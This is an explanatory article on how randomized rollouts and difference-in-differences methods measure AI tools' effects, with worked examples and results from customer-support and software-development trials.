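# What randomized rollouts and field experiments can reveal about AI's effects on society

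## How does a randomized rollout separate an effect from a coincidence?

A randomized rollout is a deployment in which chance decides who gets a new tool, or who gets it first. Companies, schools and governments seldom give everyone an AI system on the same day, because licences cost money, trainers can run only so many sessions a week, and managers like to see that a tool works before paying for the rest. If a lottery decides who waits, the people still waiting form a control group, and researchers can compare their results with those of the people who already have the tool. The rollout is then a field experiment, meaning an experiment that takes place where people really work, study or use a product. Medical researchers used this approach before today's AI in stepped-wedge trials, in which everyone ends up with the new treatment and chance sets the order. Economists now use it to study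 AI assistants in customer support, coding, education and hiring.

Random assignment matters because people who take up AI differ from people who do not. They may be keener, more skilled or more junior, or have a manager who likes new software. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a firm whose managers chose which support agents got an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of that 0.8 gap existed before the tool arrived, because the agents whom managers picked were already resolving 2.0 an hour. Some of the remaining 0.5 may also have other causes, since agents improve with practice and the workload changes with the tax season. After adjusting for such factors, the estimated effect was 0.30 problems an hour, well under half of the raw gap.

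### Potential outcomes and the control group

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person i has two: Yᵢ(1), her output if she has the tool, and Yᵢ(0), her output if she does not. The effect of the tool on her is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because in a given month she either has the tool or doesn't, so only one of the two outputs can be observed. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a review of the econometrics, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect instead, the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over a group.

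Comparing the average output of users with that of non-users gives the following:

users' average − non-users' average = average effect on users + (what users would have produced without the tool − what non-users produced without it)

The part in brackets is selection bias. In the support firm it was at least 2.0 − 1.7, or 0.3 problems an hour. A lottery makes the bracket zero on average, because a random draw is unrelated to skill, tenure, mood or anything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. The two groups will still differ by chance, but those differences shrink as the groups grow. The control group's average can then stand in for what the people with the tool would have produced without it, which nobody can observe.

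Researchers usually check that random assignment produced reasonably similar groups. In an experiment described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents, picked at random, for four weeks in early 2024. The researchers compared 24 characteristics of the two groups from before the experiment and found no significant differences.

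Luck can still put more of the strong workers in one group, so researchers report a 95 percent confidence interval, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the random assignment. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 experiments out of 100, and an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

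### Being offered a tool and using it

A firm can assign access to a tool by lottery, but it can rarely make people use it. At Alibaba, the average agent with the assistant sent one of its suggestions, edited or not, in 28.7 percent of a day's chats, and 17.9 percent of these agents never used it. Researchers can therefore estimate two effects. The effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference made by being offered the tool, whether or not anyone uses it. The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the difference the tool makes to people who use it because they were offered it.

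Suppose a firm offers an assistant to half of its staff by lottery. The control group turns out 50 units a week on average and the group with the offer turns out 52. Of the people with the offer, 40 percent use the assistant. The effect of access is 52 − 50 = 2. For the effect of use, divide by the difference in take-up:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using the tool in the offered group − share using it in the control group)

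Here the effect of use is 2 ÷ (0.40 − 0) = 5. A group of 100 people with the offer produces 200 more units than 100 people without it. Sixty of the people with the offer never used the assistant, so the extra 200 units must have come from the other 40, at 5 each. If a tenth of the control group had used the assistant on their own, which researchers call contamination, the same difference of 2 would imply an effect of use of 2 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10), or about 6.7.

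Skipping the division and comparing users with non-users inside the offered group loses the benefit of random assignment. Among Alibaba's agents, those with shorter tenure and lower customer ratings before the trial tended to use the assistant more, so a direct comparison would have made it look less effective than it was.

The division relies on four assumptions. The lottery must be unrelated to anything else that affects output (independence), and the offer must change how many people use the tool (relevance). The offer must not cause anyone to avoid the tool who would otherwise have used it (monotonicity), which holds automatically when the control group cannot get the tool. The assumption most open to doubt is that the offer changes output only through use (exclusion), so the sixty people who ignored the assistant must be exactly as productive as they would have been without the offer.

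Ni and colleagues tested exclusion by looking at agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect on them. This is somewhat reassuring, but they count a chat as assisted only if the agent sent a suggestion or copied and edited it. An agent who reads the suggested diagnosis and then types her own reply counts as a non-user in that chat. If reading the diagnosis helped her, the estimated effect of use will be too large. A test on agents who ignored the assistant altogether would probably not detect this.

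In their results, access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 percent. Dividing this by their take-up figure, 0.287, gives about 27.5 percent, close to the 27.6 percent effect of use they report. Take-up here is a share of chats, not of people, but the division works the same way.

A firm deciding whether to pay for licences needs the effect of access, which averages in the people who don't use the tool. The effect of use is closer to what the tool does when somebody works with it, but it applies only to people who used the tool because they were offered it. In the invented firm, it doesn't measure what the assistant would do for the sixty who ignored it, so a manager who made its use compulsory could not count on 5 more units from each of them.

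### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

Many rollouts are staggered, meaning they reach different groups on different dates, which may or may not be random. Researchers usually analyse them with difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in the group that got the tool and subtracts the change in the group that did not. If a team with the tool goes from 20 to 26 while a team without it goes from 24 to 27, the estimate is 6 − 3 = 3, even though the team with the tool is still behind. Subtracting each team's starting point removes lasting differences between the teams, and subtracting the other team's change removes the effect of anything that happened to everybody, such as a busy season.

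With many groups and months, researchers usually run a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the output of person or team i in month t, αᵢ is a constant for each person or team, and λₜ is a constant for each month. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once i has the tool and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is everything left over. The coefficient β is supposed to be the effect of the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this regression on the support agents they studied, with an added term for experience.

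The meaning of β depends on who set the rollout dates. If managers did, the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, the average output of early and late groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption can hold even if managers favoured strong teams, as long as those teams were not going to improve faster anyway. Roth and colleagues describe it as allowing selection bias that is the same size before and after the rollout.

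Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the tool, the groups would have followed the same trend. Suppose a team that normally produces 20 units a month has a bad month at 16, and its worried manager moves it to the front of the queue for the tool. The next month it is back at 20, as it would have been anyway, but the method wrongly attributes the gain of 4 to the tool. Analysts look for such problems by checking whether the groups moved together before the rollout, but with only a few months of noisy data, this check often misses differences in trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption itself fundamentally untestable, since it concerns what would have happened if the tool had not arrived. The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that staff who know an assistant is coming next month do not change how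 they work this month.

Random dates do away with the need to argue about trends. In any month when some people have the tool and others are still waiting, the difference between their averages is an ordinary experimental result. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, point out that random timing is technically a stronger assumption than parallel trends, but a lottery makes it true by design. They also show what it buys. Write the estimate as

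gap after the tool arrives − b × (gap before)

The estimate is the gap between early and late groups once the early groups have AI, minus b times the gap before. Setting b = 0 gives a plain comparison of averages, and b = 1 gives difference-in-differences. If the rollout dates are random, the earlier gap is zero on average, so every b gives the right answer on average and the analyst can pick the one with the narrowest interval. If managers set the dates, b has to be 1, because the earlier gap is real and, under the parallel trends assumption, would have persisted in full without AI.

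The gain in precision can be large. Chicago rolled out a training course for its police officers in a random order, and the first analysis found big reductions in complaints and in the use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error in that analysis and corrected it with the original researchers. The corrected estimate showed no significant effect on complaints, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include a fall of 33 percent. With the better choice of weights, the interval from the same data excluded any fall larger than 13 percent.

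### When early adopters serve as the controls

The two-way regression has a flaw that economists mostly overlooked until about 2018. In a simple example, two teams would both have stayed at 10 without the tool.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (tool from month 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Team B (tool from month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The tool raises Team A's output by 2 in month 2 and by 6 in month 3, and it raises Team B's output by 2 in month 3. Every effect is positive, and the average is 3.3. Between months 1 and 2, Team A gains 2 and Team B gains nothing, so difference-in-differences correctly gives 2. Between months 2 and 3, Team B gets the tool, and Team A serves as the control because its status does not change. Team B gains 2 and Team A gains 4, so the estimate is −2. It is negative because the tool is still raising Team A's output, and the method subtracts that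 rise from Team B's gain.

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, work through exactly this layout. They show that the regression returns the average of the two comparisons, which for these teams is (2 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0. In terms of the true effects, it computes

β = A's effect in month 2 + ½ × B's effect in month 3 − ½ × A's effect in month 3

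or 2 + 1 − 3. The larger Team A's eventual gain, the lower the estimate. In their own example the three effects are 1, 1 and 4, and the regression gives −0.5, so a tool that helped everybody looks harmful. Roth and colleagues use the word "clean" for comparisons with people who do not yet have the treatment, and "forbidden" for comparisons with people who already do.

Forbidden comparisons bias the estimate when effects grow over time or differ between waves. Both are likely with AI tools. Alibaba's agents used their assistant more each week, and later waves often get a better model than earlier ones did. The problem has also appeared in real data. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Abraham and Sun, 2018) estimates how a hospital stay affects the finances of older Americans. The usual regression suggested that it lowered their medical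 spending and raised their earnings. The paper's alternative method gave the plausible result, which was higher spending and lower earnings.

Two widely used remedies keep only clean comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each adoption group g in each month t:

effect(g, t) = change in group g's output from the month before adoption to t − change over the same months in people without the tool

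The comparison group is people who never get the tool or, if there are none, people who do not have it yet. The analyst then averages the estimated effects with weights chosen in advance. Sun and Abraham's method estimates the effect for each adoption group at each length of exposure, then averages across groups in proportion to their size. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) describes its reference group as the people who never get the tool or, if there are none, the last group to get it.

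Neither remedy can make up for a missing control group. With only Teams A and B, everyone has the tool by month 3, so a clean comparison can recover only Team A's effect of 2 in month 2. If we add a Team C that never gets the tool and stays at 10 throughout, we can recover all three effects, which are 2, 6 and 2. The ordinary regression then gives 2 instead of 0, because it now puts no weight on Team A's third month, but this is still well below the average effect of 3.3. To preserve a control group, some firms keep a random holdout group that goes without the tool after everyone else has it.

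In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) tested how often the flaw changes a published result by using AI agents to replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and recompute them with the newer methods. The sign changed in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons. Much of that was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to 355 estimates from 40 papers and found a higher rate of sign changes, 18.0 to 25.1 percent of comparisons. That sample is small enough for a single paper to shift the figures, but the disagreements cluster in data where people come and go and where every group eventually gets the treatment. A company rollout of an AI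 tool often has both features. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60 percent of customer support agents leave every year.

Assigning start dates by lottery solves part of this problem. Hull points to a result from earlier work with Kirill Borusyak showing that, when assignment is random, the regression can be rewritten as an average whose weights are never negative, which rules out a flipped sign. But the result assumes that the effect in a given team and month is the same however long the team has had the tool. Teams A and B violate that assumption, since a team gains 2 in its first month with the tool and Team A has gained 6 by its second. If a coin toss decided which team went first and the gains followed the same pattern, the regression would give 0 either way. It is safer to compare, month by month, the people who have the tool with the people who are still waiting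 for it.

### Assumptions that AI tools strain

Even a perfectly randomized study depends on four assumptions, and AI makes all of them harder to rely on. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which are trials that measure how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task. One researcher thought phased rollouts were an underused source of evidence, but the group mostly described problems.

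The comparison requires that one person's access not change another person's outcome. Writing a person's possible outcomes as Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) builds in this assumption, because each depends only on that person's own access. If people with the tool pass on what they learn to colleagues without it, the control group improves and the estimate comes out too low. If they instead take sales or promotions from people without it, the estimate comes out too high. Researchers call these effects spillovers and can measure them with a saturation design, which also randomizes the share of each group that gets the tool.

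The treatment must also stay the same throughout the study. A pill's formula stays fixed during a trial, but a provider can update a language model overnight without telling anyone. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing requests it used to carry out, though its name had not changed. If an update reaches every user at once, the experiment still measures the effect of having a changing product over those months. If it reaches some users earlier than others, the people with the tool no longer all receive the same treatment.

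The control group has to go without the tool, which is harder to ensure than in a drug trial. Patients in a trial's control group would struggle to get the drug, but an office worker can open a rival chatbot on her phone. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in take-up, but only if they know how much the control group used such tools, and people who broke the rules may not admit it. The interviewees suggested monitoring, locked-down laptops, and letting participants confess without penalty at the end of the study.

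Finally, the outcome has to appear before the control group gets the treatment. Alibaba gave its control agents the assistant on 20 February 2024, the day after the four-week trial closed. Four weeks was long enough to see whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. The trial could not show whether agents who rely on the assistant for a year get better or worse at doing the job without it, because by then the control agents had the assistant too.

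## What have rollouts in customer support found?

Companies that help customers by chat save every message, time every conversation and ask customers to rate it, so researchers can see in detail what an AI tool changes. Two large studies, one at an American software company and one at Alibaba, used these records to measure the effects of assistants that suggest replies to human agents. In both, the assistant made agents faster on average and helped the weaker agents most, while the best agents did slightly worse on some measures of quality. Neither study found a clear rise in the share of problems that agents solved.

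### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The data cover 3 million chats, which averaged about 40 minutes. The AI assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent decided what to send.

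The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two people ran these sessions, and the budget capped the number of agents who could have the tool. Managers chose when each agent attended and tried to send teammates to different sessions so that customers would not go short of help. The average share of a team's agents with the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021. These different start dates made a difference-in-differences comparison possible.

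Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent, or 0.30 from a base of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Customer satisfaction did not change.

The average hides large differences between agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Agents with more than a year in the job did not gain. (The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave slightly different figures, 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices.)

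The most skilled fifth of agents solved no more problems an hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. They may have little to learn from the assistant because it passes on what the best agents already do. They may also accept an adequate suggestion when they would otherwise have written a better reply. This could later make the assistant's suggestions worse, because the company uses top agents' chats to train it.

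### Did managers pick agents who were about to improve?

The company had run a randomized pilot in August 2020 with about 50 agents, half of whom got the assistant. The researchers had no records of the other half, so they compared the pilot's users with all the agents who did not yet have the tool. They found similar gains, but this comparison was not randomized.

The researchers also checked whether the managers' choices could explain the result. An agent's own start date may partly reflect how promising her manager thought she was, but the date the first person on her team got the assistant does not depend on her in the same way. They used these first dates, for each combination of employer, office and team, to predict when each agent would get access. The effects on chat length and chats per hour barely changed, and the effect on problems solved was larger, at 0.55 an hour instead of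 0.30.

This makes it unlikely that favouritism within teams produced the gain, but it doesn't rule out that the company started with whole teams that were about to improve. The size of the effect is also rather uncertain, since 0.55 is almost twice 0.30 and the extra comes from a larger effect on the resolution rate. Newer estimators that avoid using early adopters as controls gave results close to the original estimates.

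### What happened when the assistant stopped working

The agents who got faster might have learned from the assistant or only relied on it. If they had only relied on it, their chats should have slowed down whenever it was unavailable. Technical failures let the researchers test this. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion jumped from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100 percent.

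During such outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats in 15 to 25 percent less time than before they first got it. Agents were not much faster during an outage after one month of using the assistant, but they were after three. Even after long use, the gain appeared only among agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start. This is what one would expect if agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

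The evidence from outages is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats that arrived during them may have been unusual. The estimated gain was larger during outages than in normal periods, when chats were 10 to 15 percent shorter, and it would be odd if agents worked better without the assistant. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only speed. Outages of a few hours are also weak evidence of how agents would do after losing the tool for good.

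### The Alibaba experiment

At Alibaba, a lottery decided which agents got the assistant. Ni and colleagues studied agents with less than a year in the job on Taobao, the company's main shopping platform. The agents handled refunds, returns and delivery problems in chats that lasted just under eight minutes, typically with two or three open at once. The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen language models, drafted messages with a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which agents could send with one click, edit or ignore.

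The table gives the effects over the four-week trial. The effect of use is the effect of using the assistant in every chat instead of in none.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
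| Share of customers back with the same problem within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

All the effects except the last are statistically significant, but the time savings are small. Agents needed about 36 seconds on average to identify a problem, so a 7.9 percent cut saves roughly three seconds. The whole chat became about five seconds shorter. Agents at the software company saved far more because their chats were long and they spent most of that time identifying the problem.

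The estimated effect in the last row is zero, and the trial was large enough to detect a small change. About 38 percent of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, so there was plenty of room to improve. The standard error for the effect of access is 0.2 percentage points, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.4 points on either side of zero. Ni and colleagues point out that the rules on what agents could offer customers stayed the same. An agent with the assistant could explain the refund policy faster and more politely, but could not grant a refund that the policy ruled out.

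### Losses among the top agents

The researchers sorted agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents in the top fifth used the assistant least, in 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the bottom fifth.

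Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents handled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent more time away in other conversations and took 9 percent longer in total to answer each customer. The extra repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes of the end of a chat, which fits with customers feeling that the agent had left too soon. They found no sign that top agents got worse suggestions or a different mix of problems.

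Some of the pattern could be luck, since agents who had an unusually good or bad month before the trial would drift back towards their usual ratings with or without AI. Comparing each fifth with control agents from the same fifth should remove this effect, but it may not have done so here. Ratings of the bottom fifth of agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81. This implies that similar agents without the assistant would not have recovered at all, which would be surprising after four weeks of poor ratings. The assistant's effects on strong and weak agents may therefore differ less than reported. Luck is less likely to explain the rise in repeat contacts, because the researchers did not sort agents by repeat contacts.

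Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked agents by recent performance, so luck could have explained their results too. They plotted the output of strong, middling and weak agents before and after the rollout, and it rose in all three groups. If luck were the explanation, the strong agents should have got worse as the weak ones improved.

### What random assignment added

The evidence against favouritism at the software company comes from indirect checks, whereas Alibaba's lottery rules it out. Random assignment is especially useful for the finding on repeat contacts. If managers had chosen the agents, they might have picked ones who were getting harder problems, which could have hidden a real improvement. A lottery among 5,940 agents makes this unlikely.

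Alibaba's randomized trial, however, covered only recent hires and lasted four weeks, and the control agents got the assistant the day after it ended. The software company's rollout was slower and less tidy, but it let researchers follow agents for months, compare new staff with experienced staff, and see what happened when the system crashed.

### Happier customers with the same problems

Whether an assistant looks successful depends on what the company measures. At Alibaba, the assistant improved ratings but had no effect on whether customers came back with the same problem. At the software company, satisfaction did not change, but agents got through more work.

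Customers also rated only about 15 percent of Alibaba's chats. This would bias the comparison if the assistant changed which customers left a rating, but Ni and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on how likely customers were to leave one.

A third study points to the same gap between how customers feel and whether their problem goes away. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) analysed a staggered rollout at another company in 2020 and 2021, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, and found that agents' characteristics did not predict when they got the tool. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster and their messages scored higher on empathy. But customers with repeat complaints hardly became happier, because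 their complaints came from problems such as recurring delivery failures, which a kinder message does not fix. Speed could also backfire when a chatbot had already failed to help, because some customers who then got a very quick reply from a human agent thought they were still talking to the bot.

More recent tests show how easily a metric can mislead when the AI itself talks to customers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test that randomly chose which of about 2,700 users got a redesigned support assistant. The share of the assistant's replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.6 to 2.5 percent with the redesign, but the rate at which users actually reached a human hardly changed, from 8.6 to 8.2 percent. Someone who looked only at the drop in offers could conclude that the new assistant was solving many more problems, when it was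 mostly just making the offer less often.

### AI that answers customers directly

The AI assistants in the two main studies are old by 2026 standards, and companies increasingly let AI reply to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an early system of this kind on Taobao. For 17 days in August 2024, the experiment randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI system that handled standard problems by itself. They could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring algorithm also handed them chats that were going badly. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

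Only about 6 percent of chats were standard enough for the AI. Among these, chats in the group with the AI system were about 15 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher. This increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which used daily data, but it was when the researchers analysed the data by the hour. These results don't show that the AI solved problems as well as people did.

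The researchers then looked separately at the chats that the AI finished without help. These took about half as long as similar chats with a human, and customers were no more likely to come back, yet ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the AI's style. (They report a 64.6 percent cut in duration, but this is a coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of duration, and it corresponds to about 48 percent.)

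Results were worst when the algorithm detected that a customer was frustrated and handed the chat to a worker. Ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by a human, and repeat contacts were 6 points higher. Workers also sent fewer messages than after other handovers, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall ones because the experiment randomized which workers had the AI, not which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched each chat to a similar one from the control group, but a customer with an especially annoying problem might have been angry with a human too.

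In the workers' other chats, ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points, and workers switched away from customers less often, probably because the AI had taken some of the load. Over all chats, service became about 3 percent faster with no clear change in ratings. Separate results for the two groups of chats were needed to show both the benefit to the workers' other customers and the dissatisfaction among customers whose chats the AI handled.

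A more recent system did far more of the work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day test that randomly assigned customers to a new language-model system or the company's older scripted chatbot. The new system handled 80.8 percent of conversations automatically, compared with 63.3 percent for the chatbot, and human operators spent 30 percent less time per customer. Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. Customers asked for a human about equally often with both systems, in just under 12 percent of conversations. These results are hard to compare with Taobao's, because Taobao's system replaced people rather than a chatbot.

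The choice of comparison matters just as much in sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3 percent in a trial with 44,614 customers. The control group got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The trial therefore shows that an AI answer sells more than no answer, but a company can't use that result to decide whether to replace its staff. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) made both comparisons for a sales chatbot. Across 85 shopping sites, the chatbot raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with having no agent. The trial showed only that the chatbot was no more than 7 percent worse than human sales staff, although each chatbot conversation cost 1.8 percent as much as a human one.

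Companies often compare a new AI system with their previous AI system instead. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes five deployments at Nubank, a digital bank, that let more customers solve problems themselves than earlier versions had. For most uses, customer satisfaction was within a few percentage points of that of expert human agents. By that measure, the newer systems came much closer to human agents than the one on Taobao did in 2024, though Gupta is describing his own employer's product.

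### Wages, hiring and customers' later behaviour

Neither of the two main studies could measure the effect on pay. At the software company, bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of an agent's earnings and depended on targets such as chats per hour. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the assistant had probably raised some agents' bonuses. They also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them, so the extra pay might not last.

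The researchers had no data on hiring either. They calculated that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work, but they didn't establish whether it reduced its staff. They did find that agents in their first six months quit less often with the assistant, at a rate about 10 percentage points below the base of 25 percent. The managers' choices are a bigger worry for this result, because managers may have preferred to train agents they expected to stay.

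These studies also didn't track customers' long-term behaviour. Alibaba's researchers followed customers for three days, and the software company's data stopped at the satisfaction survey. A customer who leaves a good rating may still shop elsewhere next time. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports a trial with a longer follow-up. Among nearly one million online shoppers, a randomly chosen group was offered a partial refund, calculated by an AI system, and could keep the product. The others had to return the product for a full refund. Afterwards, shoppers with the AI offers bought more, but some also showed signs of exploiting the policy.

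Bloom and Moore (2026) plan to cover more of the missing outcomes in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*. They are analysing a randomized trial at a large technology firm that gave AI tools to some of its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025. They intend to measure whether workers learn or quit, and whether customers stay with the firm and do well themselves. Each customer deals only with staff from one group, so the researchers can link the customer's later behaviour to the tools. But the firm gave the tools to everyone after several quarters, so any later difference between the groups will show the effect of getting the tools earlier, not of having them at all.

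## What have coding trials found, and why is a control group now hard to keep?

Programmers store their code in systems that log every change, so software development leaves records almost as detailed as those of a support centre. Even so, trials of AI coding tools have had seemingly conflicting results. In three company experiments in 2022 and 2023, developers who used an AI assistant completed about a quarter more work. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers were slower when they could use AI. All of these trials tested tools far weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, which can carry out a whole task on their own. Trials of the newer tools are harder to run because many developers will no longer agree to work without AI.

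### Three company experiments with autocomplete

The 2022 and 2023 versions of GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each tested it on their own staff to decide how widely to adopt it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data from these tests in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Their main measure is the number of pull requests a developer completes each week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before they join the main program.

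| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept 2022 to April 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Design | Half got access, half waited | 61% got access, the rest waited | Everyone got access, in random order |
| Unit of the lottery | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training, managers' prompts | None |
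| Effect of use on pull requests | +27.4% | +17.9% | +54.0% |
| Standard error | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |

The manufacturer's experiment was a randomized staggered rollout, with new invitations going out every week. Randomly assigning whole teams, called cluster randomization, keeps colleagues who share code in the same group.

Across the 4,867 developers in the combined analysis, using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent). Merely offering developers the tool had a much smaller effect.

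The combined figure depends mostly on Microsoft because Cui and colleagues weight each company's result by its precision. The standard errors imply weights of about 64 percent for Microsoft, 30 percent for Accenture and 6 percent for the manufacturer. The manufacturer had more developers than the other two companies together, but all its developers had access within six weeks, which left little time for a difference to appear.

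Even Microsoft's trial had only a short useful period. In the first two weeks, 8.5 percent of the developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5 percent. By April, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot, so Microsoft ended the trial early and gave them access. Microsoft had told the control group nothing about the experiment, which raises a question about consent. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the weeks in which take-up differed most between the groups, such as those in March 2023.

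Pull requests are also a noisy measure. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers completed 0.86 a week on average, and in most weeks a developer completed none. With so much variation, even a trial with thousands of developers gives a wide confidence interval.

The lottery still changed the estimates. When the researchers ignored it and used difference-in-differences on whoever had adopted Copilot, they got 7.6 percent at Microsoft and 52.7 percent at Accenture. The first figure is well below the experimental estimate and the second is well above it, so adjusting both in the same direction could not have corrected the bias.

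The researchers left a second Accenture experiment out of the main result. Accenture had abandoned it after laying off 42 percent of the participants, and there were no records of who used Copilot. A rough estimate for that experiment is a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including it lowers the combined effect to 21 percent.

Evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the success rate of attempts to compile code fell by 17 percent. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, much like the new support agents in the previous section. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which used a classifier to spot AI-written code by 160,097 developers on GitHub, found instead that the gains went to senior developers. That study was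 not randomized, and it estimated that AI raised output by only 3.6 percent.

### A lottery over tasks instead of people

Pull request counts can mislead even in a large sample, because a developer using AI might split the same work into more pieces. Her count would rise although she got no more done. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, designed a trial to avoid this problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

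Sixteen developers took part in the trial. They had worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public, for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers had fixed the list before the coin flip, so AI could not change which tasks counted. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less. This is why 16 people and 246 tasks were enough to detect an effect.

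When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but by chance the AI condition had slightly longer tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19 percent estimate corrects for this.

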